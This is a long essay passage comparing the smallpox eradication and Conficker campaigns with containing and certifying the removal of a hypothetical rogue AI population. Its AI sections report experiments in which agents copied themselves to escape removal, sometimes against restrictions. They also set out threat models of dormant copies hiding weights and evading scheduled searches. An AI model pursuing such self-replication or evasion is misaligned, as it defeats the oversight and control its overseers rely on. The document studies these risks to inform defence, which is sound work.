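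There are two useful accounts of the response to the Conficker worm. Piscitello wrote *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) as a security specialist at ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. Core members also commented on the draft and helped write its recommendations, so it is partly a self-assessment.

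On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that Conficker later used. The Rendon Group dates the worm's release to about a month after that. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Each infected computer used a formula to generate a list of 250 domain names every day, then tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's writers had the same formula, so they could register one of the day's names and put their instructions there. Researchers soon worked out the formula too and began registering the names first. But infected computers accepted only instructions with the writers' digital signature, so the researchers could not use the names to send out a program to remove the worm.

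At first, a small company, Support Intelligence, did much of this work, registering 500 names a day at its own expense. Other firms then joined in, as did the registries, the organisations that manage endings such as .com. On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced the coalition publicly and offered 250,000 dollars for information leading to the conviction of the worm's writers. The table is based on the Rendon Group's account of how the worm changed.

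| New version | What defenders had done | What the writers changed |
|---|---|---|
| B, 29 December 2008 | Cut off an outside file the worm needed to look up where computers were | Built the file into the worm, and added spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
| B++, mid-February 2009 | Registered the daily domain names in advance | Added a way to update the worm without using a particular domain name |
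| C, by early March 2009 | Blocked the names used by earlier versions and announced a joint campaign | Raised the daily list to 50,000 names under more than 100 endings, and let infected computers pass updates directly to each other |

Version C appeared within three weeks of Microsoft's announcement and was due to start using the longer list on 1 April. The defenders had less than three weeks to get registries in more than 100 countries to block the names, and some registries refused to act without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because each extra name or registry is another chance for the defenders to make a mistake.

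The longer list had a cost for the writers too. A computer with the early version tried all 250 names, so a single name that the defenders missed could reach every infected machine. With version C, each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000, so one missed name would reach about 1% of them in a day. But a modest failure by the defenders would still have been serious. If they had blocked 99.8% of the list and the writers had registered the remaining 100 names, the share of computers trying at least one of them that day would have been

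1 − (1 − 100/50,000)^500 ≈ 63%.

Computers that fetched an update could then have passed it to others. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a distraction and that this direct exchange was the real threat.

According to the Rendon Group, members saw preventing the worm's writers from gaining control of the infected computers as their biggest success, and failing to clean those computers as their biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B were still on somewhere between 5 and 13 million machines. Version C had fallen from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. A few members doubted that cleaning every machine had ever been realistic.

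The blocking cut the writers off from millions of machines, but not from all of them. They still moved nearly a million computers from the older versions to C. On 7 April they released another version that installed software for sending spam on those machines, along with a program that frightened users into paying for fake protection. It is also unclear how hard the writers tried. The Rendon Group suggests that publicity may have scared them off or that they may have been waiting for a better moment.

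In smallpox terms, the Working Group stopped the infected computers from getting worse but did not cure them. The patch still protected computers against the flaw it was written for, but Conficker's writers added ways to spread that it did not cover. A USB stick could infect a patched computer, and someone who cleaned a machine could reinfect it with files saved on the same stick. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, warns network operators that finding Conficker means very old, infected systems are still running.

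### AI agents that lose their copies

Conficker's writers had to notice each countermeasure, write new code and release it, which took weeks. A rogue AI agent might be able to do all of this itself. The OpenAI agents described earlier found another way to communicate within days of losing their first message board.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested malicious instructions on OpenClaw, tested how agents respond when something keeps removing their copies in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. The agents ran as services on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and could issue commands to the software that managed it. The researchers told each agent that its main mission was to keep its service continuously available, that the cluster might remove running instances of it to save resources, and that it had to act if it saw their number falling. They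 did not mention copying.

An automated process then began removing instances from the agent's deployment, the managed set of instances it belonged to. Requesting more instances in the same deployment had no lasting effect, because the process kept removing them. To escape, the agent had to notice this and create a separate deployment. The researchers ran ten trials with each of 21 models, counting some twice because they tested those both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

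| Model | Started at least one new copy | Escaped to a separate deployment | Made more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

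The 21 agents started a new copy in 131 of 210 trials and escaped in 25. Eighteen started a copy at least once, but only seven escaped.

In one successful run, the agent first asked for 11 instances in its original deployment. It checked the count, looked at the limits on the cluster, and then created a backup deployment from the same software. It changed its method within a single run because its first method was not working, which no mosquito or virus can do.

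The result is weak evidence about whether AI agents want to survive. The agents had been told to keep the service running, and making copies was a sensible way to do it. They had permission to run the commands they used, and the only obstacle was an automatic process that did not react to what they did. Agents running on closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, copied only their software and settings, while the model itself stayed on its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues defend the simplified setup by comparing it to a crash test, and argue that many individual developers give agents this much freedom on their own clusters.

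They also tried a direct threat, in a different task where agents had to keep a busy service responding quickly. Most agents did so by adding copies of themselves. When the researchers told them not to use any of the cluster's resources, the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%. It rose to 30% when they added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a threat to survival can weaken an agent's respect for rules, but each condition had only ten trials, so the increase amounts to one extra run. Their results table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself completely under the restriction, while Claude Sonnet 4 went on copying itself in every trial, with or without the threat, although they credit the Claude models with obeying.

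*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) contains the same escape figures. It comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the earlier paper and shares several authors with it, and the two tables match. Both publications report the same experiment, so the second does not confirm the first. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on other risks, but the models in the escape test all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

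Many of the agents also adapted badly. One running on Qwen2.5-72B kept asking for nine instances in the shrinking deployment, even as they kept disappearing. Another, on Qwen3-32B, created a new deployment and then tried to create it again. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent escaped, but it saw the original deployment still shrinking, decided that it had failed, and created a second new deployment that it didn't need. In the busy-service task, an agent on Qwen3-8B made extra copies of the first service in an alphabetical list instead of its own.

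Sceptics can reasonably say that such agents are closer to the malaria parasite than to Conficker's writers, because they try things and sometimes succeed. But the human planners made mistakes too. Conficker's writers put the date 1 April 2009 directly into version C, so the defenders knew exactly when the longer list would come into use. Planning is therefore a matter of degree, and pursuers could exploit a clumsy planner's errors. For example, an agent that makes nine copies when three would be enough is easier to notice.

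That reassurance may not last. Claude models improved very quickly in Palisade's test of copying between machines, and the ability to recognise a countermeasure could improve similarly fast. A population of copies can also survive if only some of them adapt well. If one copy in ten works out how to avoid removal, pursuers can remove the other nine but will still be dealing with the tenth a month later.

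### Which methods would still work

A rogue AI population would evolve even if none of its members planned anything. Copies would differ in their notes, settings and choice of hosts. Pursuers would find the easiest ones to detect first, so the survivors would tend to be less conspicuous. If those survivors made copies with the same notes and settings, the population would become harder to find.

Most of the smallpox method could cope with a target that adapts, because repeated searches, isolation and tracing the source of each case do not depend on any single tool. The individual tools need more care, since resistance can defeat them. Doctors now treat malaria with combinations of drugs, so that a parasite that survives one is likely to die from the other. If one parasite in a million resists each drug, and resistance to one does not help against the other, only one in a trillion resists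 both. Pursuers could similarly cut off a copy's network connection, cancel its passwords and freeze its payment account at the same moment. Doing these one at a time would let the copies that survived each step multiply. Regularly testing detection methods would also matter more than it did for smallpox, since a method that worked in March might stop working by June.

Planning weakens these defences. A copy that loses its payment account can infer that its network connection may be next and prepare for that, instead of relying on luck to survive it. The one-in-a-trillion odds no longer apply, because the copy can work on both problems. It can also tell other copies what it has learned. A resistant mosquito passes its resistance only to its offspring, but OpenAI's agents shared what they had found with others that were already running.

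The strongest measures still work when the opponent knows all about them. Conficker's writers could read about Microsoft's patch, and it still closed the flaw. The writers relied on the same principle when they signed their instructions, because researchers knew how the signature worked but could not forge it. Blocking domain names was a weaker measure because it worked only as long as the writers kept using a list that the defenders could cover. For rogue AI, wiping a server and replacing stolen passwords would be stronger measures, while a filter that looks for a known pattern of behaviour would be a weaker one.

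The Indian programme's checks on its own searchers would also be useful against rogue AI. A search that misses half the villages is bad whatever the target is, and a target that can plan would make it worse by moving into the missed half. But the visits would have to be unpredictable. Villagers could know when the smallpox searchers were due without affecting the result, but an AI population that learned the schedule could keep its copies dormant during each search and restart them afterwards.

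Foege's team tested containment in eastern Nigeria almost two years before the rest of the region adopted it. Trying a method in one place first would be risky against a target that can plan, because a trial would reveal the method to any copy that survived, and a campaign that moved from region to region would give copies elsewhere time to prepare. Pursuers would do better to rehearse on test systems cut off from the internet and then act in as many places as possible at once. This would take much more coordination than the smallpox programme had, since countries joined it at different times and some were years behind others.

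Pursuers would also have to be careful about what they published. The smallpox programme could advertise its rewards on every tenth house, but Conficker's writers followed security research closely enough to use a new encryption method barely two months after its publication. The Rendon Group, working with core members of the Working Group, recommended among other things agreeing rules for publishing research while an operation is under way. The problem could be worse for AI, because developers train models on public text, and an account of how investigators caught one generation of agents may end up in the training data of the next. But keeping the methods secret would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the searchers were doing their job.

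## Stored virus, stored weights

A rogue AI copy that expected a search could shut down, leave its files on a disk and restart after the searchers had moved on. The smallpox virus could not hide in its hosts this way. Outside laboratories, it lived in people who were ill or soon would be, and every patient either died or recovered with lasting immunity and no virus left in the body. Once eradication teams had ended the remaining infections, almost the only virus left was what people had kept on purpose or forgotten to throw away.

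### Why the virus had nowhere to wait

Variola, the smallpox virus, probably did not stay in the body after recovery. The chickenpox virus, by contrast, stays in the nerves for life and can return decades later as shingles. Related viruses often reappear in transplant patients, whose drugs suppress the immune system. If variola had also lain inactive in survivors, doctors would probably have seen it return in the same way, but they never did, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Virus on clothes and bedding could infect people for days or weeks, but not for years. Smallpox therefore needed a steady supply of people who had never had it, and it could not persist in an isolated population of fewer than 200,000.

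Animals worried the programme's staff more, because one eradication campaign had already failed when the disease turned out to have an animal host. In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Commission set out to eradicate yellow fever worldwide. Its advisers believed that the virus passed only between people, carried by *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that lives in towns, and that clearing the mosquito from a few centres of infection would therefore end the disease. Doctors in Colombia had noticed as early as 1907 that some people caught yellow fever in the forest. When the disease broke out in the same place in 1916, investigators found no *Aedes aegypti* there and decided that the diagnosis must be wrong. In the 1930s, surveys found antibodies to the virus in forest monkeys in both Africa and South America. Health workers could still free a city of yellow fever by getting rid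 of its mosquitoes, but the virus could always come back from the forest.

The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, ran into a similar problem much later. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 14 in 2023. But since 2012 investigators in Chad have been finding the worm in dogs, more than a thousand of them in some years. Infected dogs release larvae into ponds, as infected people do, so the campaign now has to keep dogs away from the water as well.

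Monkeys and apes could catch smallpox too. Two orang-utans in the Jakarta zoo caught it during an epidemic in 1949, and one died. In one experiment the infection passed from monkey to monkey five or six times and then died out. Wild populations of any one species were probably too small to sustain it. Epidemiologists traced thousands of outbreaks in Africa and Asia during the campaign, none of them to an animal.

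The one serious scare came between 1964 and 1975, when laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow reported that monkey cells and wild animals from Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) contained a virus indistinguishable from variola. If they were right, smallpox had a reservoir in the African forest. The Moscow laboratory had found the virus in 4 of 61 animals, but the CDC found none in 930 animals from the same region. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* concludes that the samples had most likely been contaminated with variola that the laboratories already had in storage.

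### What the campaign left out

WHO's expert groups defined eradication as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". Some experts had wanted the campaign to destroy the virus itself. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the official history, WHO declined because destroying every laboratory stock in the world was "impracticable and unenforceable". Investigators could check whether the disease had stopped spreading, and WHO required two years without a case before they did so.

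Live virus also existed outside laboratories. For centuries before Jenner, people in several countries had practised variolation, deliberately infecting someone with smallpox in the hope of a milder illness followed by immunity. Some practitioners kept material from old cases for this purpose. In 1958 variolation caused 126 cases in the Chinese province of Yunnan, a year after the last known case there. Further outbreaks followed between 1962 and 1965 in Inner Mongolia and neighbouring Shanxi, the first about six years after those regions had last reported smallpox. People infected by variolators started these outbreaks, though nobody has worked out how the disease spread from them.

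The Chinese authorities stopped the practice, and China has recorded no case since 1965. But WHO did not learn of the 1960s outbreaks until 1984, four years after it declared the world free of smallpox. The declaration was still correct, but that had depended on local officials dealing with stored virus in northern China that WHO knew nothing about.

WHO had also worried about variolators in Afghanistan, where the practice continued into the 1970s. Tests rarely found live virus in material they had kept for a year, so that danger faded on its own.

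Laboratory stocks lasted much longer. In 1975 WHO began asking governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories whether they held variola, and identified 75 laboratories that did. Most kept it for comparison, so that they could recognise smallpox in a suspicious sample, and had not thought to destroy it when the disease disappeared from their countries. Of the 75, 57 had destroyed their stocks or handed them over by July 1977. Some directors who had told WHO in good faith that they had no variola later found it in their laboratories.

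Forgotten vials turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. The official history warned that more might remain in freezers nobody had cleaned out, and that new staff would not know what they were. In 2014 employees on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials labelled "variola" in an unused part of a storage room. They probably dated from the 1950s, and the virus inside was still alive. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015 under WHO supervision. The vials had gone unnoticed for nearly 40 years after WHO began asking laboratories to look, even though few countries have better records than the United States.

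### Birmingham, 1978

The last person to die of smallpox caught it from a known stock of the virus. Janet Parker was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where she worked one floor above a laboratory that British authorities had approved for work with variola. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, in Somalia. A week later, a doctor mistook her rash for a reaction to an antibiotic. Another doctor sent her to hospital on 24 August, where staff suspected smallpox, and Henry Bedson, the head of the smallpox laboratory, examined her samples that evening. She died on 11 September. Her mother, vaccinated on the day of the diagnosis, had a mild case and recovered. Health workers traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's other close contacts, and nobody else caught the disease.

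Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, considered five possible sources, including virus left in Parker's studio since 1966, when another photographer there had caught smallpox. The laboratory seemed the obvious source, but the investigators could not question Parker or Bedson, who had killed himself. They reached no definite conclusion about how the virus had travelled from one floor to the next. The government's safety regulator later prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case. The minister who published the report in 1980 wrote that the route "remained unexplained".

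The Birmingham outbreak was Britain's third from a laboratory in twelve years. The one in 1966 had affected 73 people, and another in London in 1973 had killed two. WHO treated Birmingham as an imported case, so it did not count against eradication. The decision was reasonable, because the outbreak ended after two patients. It also shows how much the claim of eradication depended on public health staff being ready to contain any virus that escaped.

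The outbreak persuaded many laboratories to give up their variola, and five of the eight European laboratories that still held it had done so by the end of 1979. South Africa held out longer, because its political isolation made its officials doubt that anyone would help them diagnose a suspected case. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of WHO's history, reports that they changed their minds when a British scientist supplied fragments of the virus's DNA, which could not cause infection but were good enough for comparison. South Africa destroyed its stocks in December 1983, leaving one declared stock in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

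### The dispute over the last two stocks

A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that both countries destroy their stocks. WHO describes the debate that followed as "lengthy and complex". In 1996 its member states agreed to destroy the stocks in June 1999. They later postponed this until 2002, and then allowed both countries to keep the virus for approved research. The stocks are still in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia, where Russia moved the Moscow collection.

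People who want the virus destroyed point to the 1978 Birmingham outbreak. They also note that vaccine makers grow vaccinia, not variola, so a country could fight an outbreak without the stocks. In 2010, independent experts appointed by WHO found that keeping live virus served no essential public health purpose, and many veterans of the eradication campaign agree. But Grant reports in *Researchers* that three scientists, led by Inger Damon of the CDC, asked for a delay because there was more research to do. Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, argued in 2011 that nobody had checked whether other countries had given up their stocks, so destroying the two known ones might leave the virus only in the hands of people who had hidden it.

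The dispute changed again in 2018, when a Canadian team reported that it had synthesized horsepox, a relative of variola, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The official history had described the possibility that someone would rebuild variola itself 30 years earlier. The horsepox work showed that a virus from this family can be made from its genetic sequence without a stored sample, and variola's sequence has been public for decades.

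This result weakens the arguments for both destroying and keeping the last vials. If variola can be rebuilt, destroying the vials no longer guarantees that the disease is gone for good, and researchers who needed the virus in an emergency could make it again. The stocks therefore matter less than they did in 1986, and control over who can order the DNA matters more.

### Weights as a reservoir

"Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments" (2018) suggested that variola, a relative of horsepox, could also be rebuilt from its genetic sequence. AI weights are entirely information, which makes them harder to eliminate than any frozen stock of virus.

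Keeping variola alive took a freezer and people who knew what was in it, while weights need only a disk. The largest model in Palisade's copying experiment takes up 119 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick. Disks eventually fail, but a copy made beforehand is identical to the original. A file can also be copied a thousand times without being used up, unlike a vial of virus, which has to be divided.

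WHO could at least write to virus laboratories, because there was a list of them. No such list could exist for weights, since a file might be in an automatic backup, on a retired drive or in the cloud account of someone who left the company. Its owner might honestly deny having it, as some laboratory directors did with the virus.

Published models are harder still to eradicate. Taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can post it somewhere else. Most holders would also have good reasons to refuse a request to delete theirs. By 1977 few laboratories had any use for variola, so they lost little by giving it up, but a business that runs its customer service on an open model would have to find a replacement for the model.

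Publishing weights also makes copying easier for a rogue system. In a minority of the successful runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face, without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. Wiping every infected machine would not remove that source. The hosting site could check who was downloading or remove a model, but a system that already had a copy would not need the site.

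Unpublished models are more like the variola in Atlanta, because they have few holders, all of whom are known and have an interest in security. If somebody steals a model's weights and is caught early, investigators may be able to find every copy, but they could rarely be sure they had. If they found three copies on the thief's computers, the files would not show whether there had ever been a fourth.

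Stored weights seem less dangerous than stored virus for two reasons. First, a vial of variola contained everything needed to restart smallpox and could do so by accident, as happened in Birmingham, whereas a weights file does nothing until someone or something runs it as an agent. Second, the weights are not specific to the rogue system. People run open models every day for ordinary purposes, using the same file a rogue copy would use. Restarting a particular rogue system would also require its instructions, and its notes, stolen passwords and account details would make a restart much easier.

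Pursuers can cancel the passwords, close the accounts and patch the weaknesses described in the notes. A copy restarted afterwards would have to find new machines and money. Instructions are harder to deal with because they are short. A single written instruction was enough to start Palisade's chain of copies, and a person could write another in a few minutes.

The other reason is that a dormant copy becomes outdated. A model stored in 2026 and restarted in 2029 would face defenders with three more years of patches and better tools. That could make it easier to catch if people had installed the patches. Some of the computers that Conficker infected kept running old software for years, so a copy from 2026 might still find many machines with software from that time.

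### Restarting after the restrictions lift

The smallpox programme could relax once the last ring of vaccinated people had stopped the virus from spreading. A guard could leave a patient's house when the scabs fell off, because the patient could no longer infect anyone. The programme did not need separate steps to stop the spread and to remove the cause.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that responding to rogue AI in catastrophic cases, where regaining control is extremely costly, would need both containment and threat neutralisation. Containment comes first and cuts a system off from things it depends on, such as data centres and networks, using more drastic measures as the danger increases. It can succeed even if the system survives, as long as the system can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralisation then removes the system itself, and this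 has to happen before anyone lifts the restrictions. Otherwise the surviving copies can start again, and lifting the restrictions "resets the clock".

Containment lowers the reproduction number, R, while it lasts but does not remove dormant copies. When the restrictions end, R goes back to what it was. In the earlier invented example, the population grows by 10% a week. If containment eliminated all 1,000 active copies but missed ten dormant ones, which restarted on the day the restrictions lifted, the population would be back to 1,000 in about 48 weeks.

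The number of dormant copies that restart together can also matter. If the copies have to cooperate to succeed, a small group may not be able to keep going. In the earlier illustration the critical population size was 223, so 50 restarted copies would dwindle and 300 would grow. Pursuers could therefore miss some dormant copies without the population recovering, although they could not know how many they had missed. The number they could miss would also shrink as models improved.

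A person or an active copy elsewhere might restart a dormant copy. Gruetzemacher adds that a system might prepare for its own return by hiding its weights in advance and leaving a simple program to restart it when the restrictions seem to be ending. His scenario is hypothetical, and he admits that it would take long-term planning and considerable skill at breaking into other people's devices. The agents in the 2026 incidents were not close to this, but they were not trying to survive a search either.

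Waiting does not help pursuers much against a dormant copy of a rogue AI. People infected with smallpox fell ill after about two weeks, so a team that saw no new cases for a few months could be fairly confident that transmission had stopped. A dormant copy has no incubation period. If it can detect when restrictions lift, it can stay inactive until then, and its inactivity gives pursuers no evidence that it is gone.

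Gruetzemacher considers three ways to deal with hidden copies. Computers could restart in a limited "safe mode" while investigators examine them, which would give a copy fewer opportunities when it started running again. Authorities could replace the networks and computers, which he thinks would bring nearly complete confidence that no copy remained. They could also keep the restrictions indefinitely. He doubts that anyone would replace everything unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival, and he expects great pressure to switch things back on while a hidden system stayed inactive. That pressure would be hard to resist, because a country that had been without the internet for a month would want it back, and nobody could point to an active copy as a reason to wait.

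### What "eradicated" could mean for AI

A campaign against a rogue AI could have one of two aims. The weaker is to leave no active population, which matches WHO's definition of smallpox eradication. The stronger is to leave no file from which the population could restart, which corresponds to extinction of the virus, something WHO never attempted.

For smallpox, the weaker aim was almost as good. Stored virus was scarce, its known holders wanted to keep it contained, and anything that escaped spread slowly enough to catch, so countries could stop protecting themselves. Albania and France, the last two with routine smallpox vaccination, ended it in 1984, and travellers no longer need a smallpox vaccination certificate. These savings were a major reason to eradicate the disease instead of just controlling it.

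If the rogue system ran on a published model, only the weaker aim would be possible, and it would bring much smaller savings. The weights would still be on thousands of disks, and anyone could start the model again. People would have to go on patching, checking accounts and watching for copies for as long as the model could do harm. This is closer to what happened with yellow fever, which health workers removed from many cities but could keep out only by continuing to control the mosquitoes. Calling the weaker aim eradication would encourage governments to stop too early.

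If the weights had never left a few known places, the stronger aim would be worth attempting. The developer could delete the model, and investigators could track down any stolen files. They might disagree about whether to keep one copy for study, just as virologists do about variola. A captured copy would let them test detection methods against the real system, but someone could steal it again. Records of what the system did might serve some of the same purpose, as the harmless DNA fragments did for South Africa. Even deletion would not be final, because a developer with similar data and enough computing power could train a model with much the same abilities, much as a lab might recreate variola from ordered DNA.

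The weaker aim would be easier to accept if staying prepared cost little. After 1980 WHO kept a reserve of smallpox vaccine, which by 1985 was enough for some 300 million people. Storing and testing it cost about 24,000 dollars a year, and tests had shown that a British batch made in 1963 was almost as strong 13 years later. Tools for finding AI copies would go out of date sooner. Someone would have to test them against each new generation of models and pay for that work in years when nothing seemed wrong.

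## Proving that none are left

Countries would save money on smallpox only when they stopped vaccinating, and few governments would stop just because WHO said its own programme had succeeded. Many people had doubted throughout the campaign that eradication was possible. WHO had to convince governments that no cases were being reported because smallpox was gone, and not because cases were being missed.

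The doubts were reasonable. Iran reported no cases after 1963, but smallpox became established there again around 1971, when a WHO consultant and other foreign health staff reported that it might be present. That same year, WHO and the Indian government did not know about serious outbreaks in a West Bengal refugee camp until an American epidemiologist noticed smallpox patients in a television news film.

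### The certification procedure

Certification is a formal judgment by independent experts that transmission has stopped everywhere. WHO had already tried something similar for malaria, and health officials in the Americas had done so for the mosquito that carries yellow fever. Those campaigns had shown that visiting experts could not establish on their own that a country was clear, so they had to rely on the country's records and test how good those records were. For smallpox, each country therefore wrote a report, and an international commission came to check it.

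*Smallpox and Its Eradication* lists what the reports had to contain. For the routine reporting system, they had to state how many health units the country had, how many of the expected reports had arrived, and what officials had done about each suspected case. They also had to describe special searches, in which mobile teams usually visited enough places to cover at least 20 to 25% of the population, concentrating on areas with poor health services, recent outbreaks or an infected neighbour. The last six countries to be cleared searched house to house several times, and assessors checked the work.

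Pockmark surveys looked for past cases. About 70% of people who survived the Asian form of variola major, the severe strain, had permanent facial scars. Surveyors treated five or more pits at least 2 millimetres wide as a sign of smallpox. They examined children, asked villagers when each scarred child had been ill, and compared the answer with the date of the last reported case. Surveys in 34 African and 5 Asian countries found no child who had fallen ill after the last reported case. Scars from known outbreaks also helped check the surveyors' work. Where smallpox had been common until 1970, some children under 15 were bound to have scars in 1976, so a team that found none had probably not looked properly.

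Scars were little help where the mild strain, variola minor, had circulated. In Somalia only 7% of patients had five or more pits a year after recovery. Health workers there collected specimens from people with chickenpox and other rashes, and WHO sent the specimens to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. The two laboratories tested 288 specimens in 1974 and more than 4,200 a year in 1978 and 1979, about three-quarters of them from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. None tested positive for smallpox after October 1977.

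India added a rumour register in 1974. Officials entered every suspected case, and later every case of fever with a rash, and qualified staff investigated each one. WHO opened an international register in 1978. That year it also offered 1,000 dollars for the first report of a laboratory-confirmed case that had spread from person to person. Reports came in immediately, some from France and the United States. All were false alarms, and nobody ever collected the reward.

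The first international commission, which examined South America in 1973, did its job badly. The Brazilian government insisted that its own secretary of public health chair the commission, although Brazil was the main country under examination. Several members had worked in the eradication programme, and the commission reviewed the records superficially. It then recommended that the continent continue routine vaccination, which would have lost most of the benefit of eradication. South America did turn out to be free of smallpox.

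WHO chose the next commission, for Indonesia in 1974, more carefully. It asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because any smallpox left in Indonesia would probably reach those countries first. Both nominees arrived sceptical. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. Julie Sulianti Saroso, a senior official in the Indonesian health ministry, invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". WHO's smallpox staff were glad to have the sceptics, because their agreement would carry more weight than a supporter's. Sulianti Saroso also sat on the commission, though WHO later let a country's own officials do so only in special cases.

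Later commissions usually spent two or three days in the capital reading the report, then split into teams of one or two people and travelled for one to three weeks. The members chose each day's villages themselves and favoured areas with poor records. They could examine only a tiny share of the population, so they judged whether the country's searchers would have found smallpox if there had been any. A commission could either say that it was satisfied or list the further steps it needed to see. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries took part.

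WHO decided that 79 countries needed special measures. International commissions certified 63 of them, and experts assessed the other 16 through visits or detailed reports. The remaining countries only had to declare that they had gone at least two years without a case, and 121 countries and territories did so. In 1978 WHO appointed a Global Commission to judge the evidence as a whole, since its own smallpox staff had a stake in the answer. The Global Commission agreed its final report in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusions unanimously on 8 May 1980. Frank Fenner, who chaired the Global Commission, later became the lead author of the official history, so its account of certification is partly a self-assessment.

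### Two years without a case

A country had to keep searching for at least two years without finding a case before a commission could certify it. The official history calls the choice of two years "an arbitrary one", and experts adopted it in 1967 without much discussion. It proved cautious, because the outbreaks that health workers found in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria after they thought transmission had stopped came to light within 10 to 34 weeks. After smallpox had gone from India and its neighbours, WHO's staff thought one year would be enough in countries that had kept up active searching, but they kept the two-year rule to be safe.

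A long wait could make up for weak searching. By the time a commission visited western Africa in 1976, active searches there had largely lapsed, but nearly six years had passed since the last case. Smallpox could not have survived that long without causing many hundreds of cases. Local health staff had noticed outbreaks of other serious and unusual diseases, Lassa fever and Ebola, within six months, so they would probably have noticed smallpox too.

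The effect of waiting can be put as arithmetic. Suppose that smallpox is still spreading somewhere and that in each generation of infection there is a chance *d* that someone notices it. The chance that it goes unnoticed for *n* generations in a row is (1 − *d*)^*n*. At 14 days per generation, two years would contain 52 generations. Taking 40, or about 18 days each, is more cautious. If *d* is only 10%, an invented figure, the chance of 40 silent generations is

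0.9^40 ≈ 1.5%.

This is the chance of hearing nothing if smallpox is still there. The chance that smallpox is still there, given that nobody has heard anything, also depends on how likely it seemed at the start. If that probability was *p*, it becomes

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p].

Even odds at the start again give a probability of about 1.5% that smallpox remains. A sceptic who began 90% sure that it remained would still put the probability at about 12%, and might reasonably ask for another year. But a 10% chance of detection is low for smallpox, since even India found more than half of its known outbreaks within 14 days.

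The result is very different for a target that hides during searches. The table starts from even odds each time, and all its detection rates are invented.

| Chance of being noticed in each generation | Chance of staying unseen for 40 generations | Probability that the target is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 49% |

In the last row, two years without a detection give the searchers almost no evidence that none are left. They would need about 4,200 generations without a detection, or more than 200 years, to be as confident as in the first row.

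The calculation also assumes that every surviving chain of infection is equally easy to find. Suppose that one in ten would be in a place that searchers never reach, and that the 10% rate applies to the rest. The chance of 40 silent generations is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015, or about 11%. Starting from even odds, the probability that smallpox remains falls only to about 10%, and no amount of waiting would bring it below 9%. Only searching the unreached places could lower it further, which is a good reason for commissioners to pick the areas with the worst records.

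### Polio and silent infection

Polio is much harder to certify as eradicated than smallpox because most people who catch it never look ill. Type 1, the only one of the three wild types still circulating, paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects. At that rate, a chain of 600 infections would have about a 5% chance of causing no paralysis.

In the polio campaign, health workers report every child under 15 with sudden weakness or paralysis in the limbs, known as acute flaccid paralysis, and laboratories test the child's stool. Most of these children do not have polio, but an endemic country should still find at least two non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children, because a lower rate suggests that health workers are missing cases. The smallpox programme used chickenpox reports in much the same way. For polio, laboratories also test sewage, which can contain virus from people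 who never become ill.

Kew, Cochi and colleagues (2014), in *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*, say certification requires at least three years without finding the wild virus, with surveillance good enough to have found it. Some of the support for three years came from a 1996 paper by Eichner and Dietz, who modelled silent and paralytic infections to estimate how likely it was that the virus was still spreading as time passed since the last paralytic case. After three years without a paralytic case, they were 95% confident that no infections remained. Their model assumed that health workers would report every paralytic case, and it left out sewage testing.

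*A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* notes that two earlier models suggested waiting three years or more without a case before concluding that transmission had stopped, while two others, built specifically for northern Nigeria, found that one year could be enough. Nigeria had what was then its last known case in July 2014, and was declared to have interrupted transmission in September 2015. In July 2016, after 23 months with no detections, the virus reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno. It was distantly related to a virus last found in the region in 2013, which suggested that it had been spreading there undetected.

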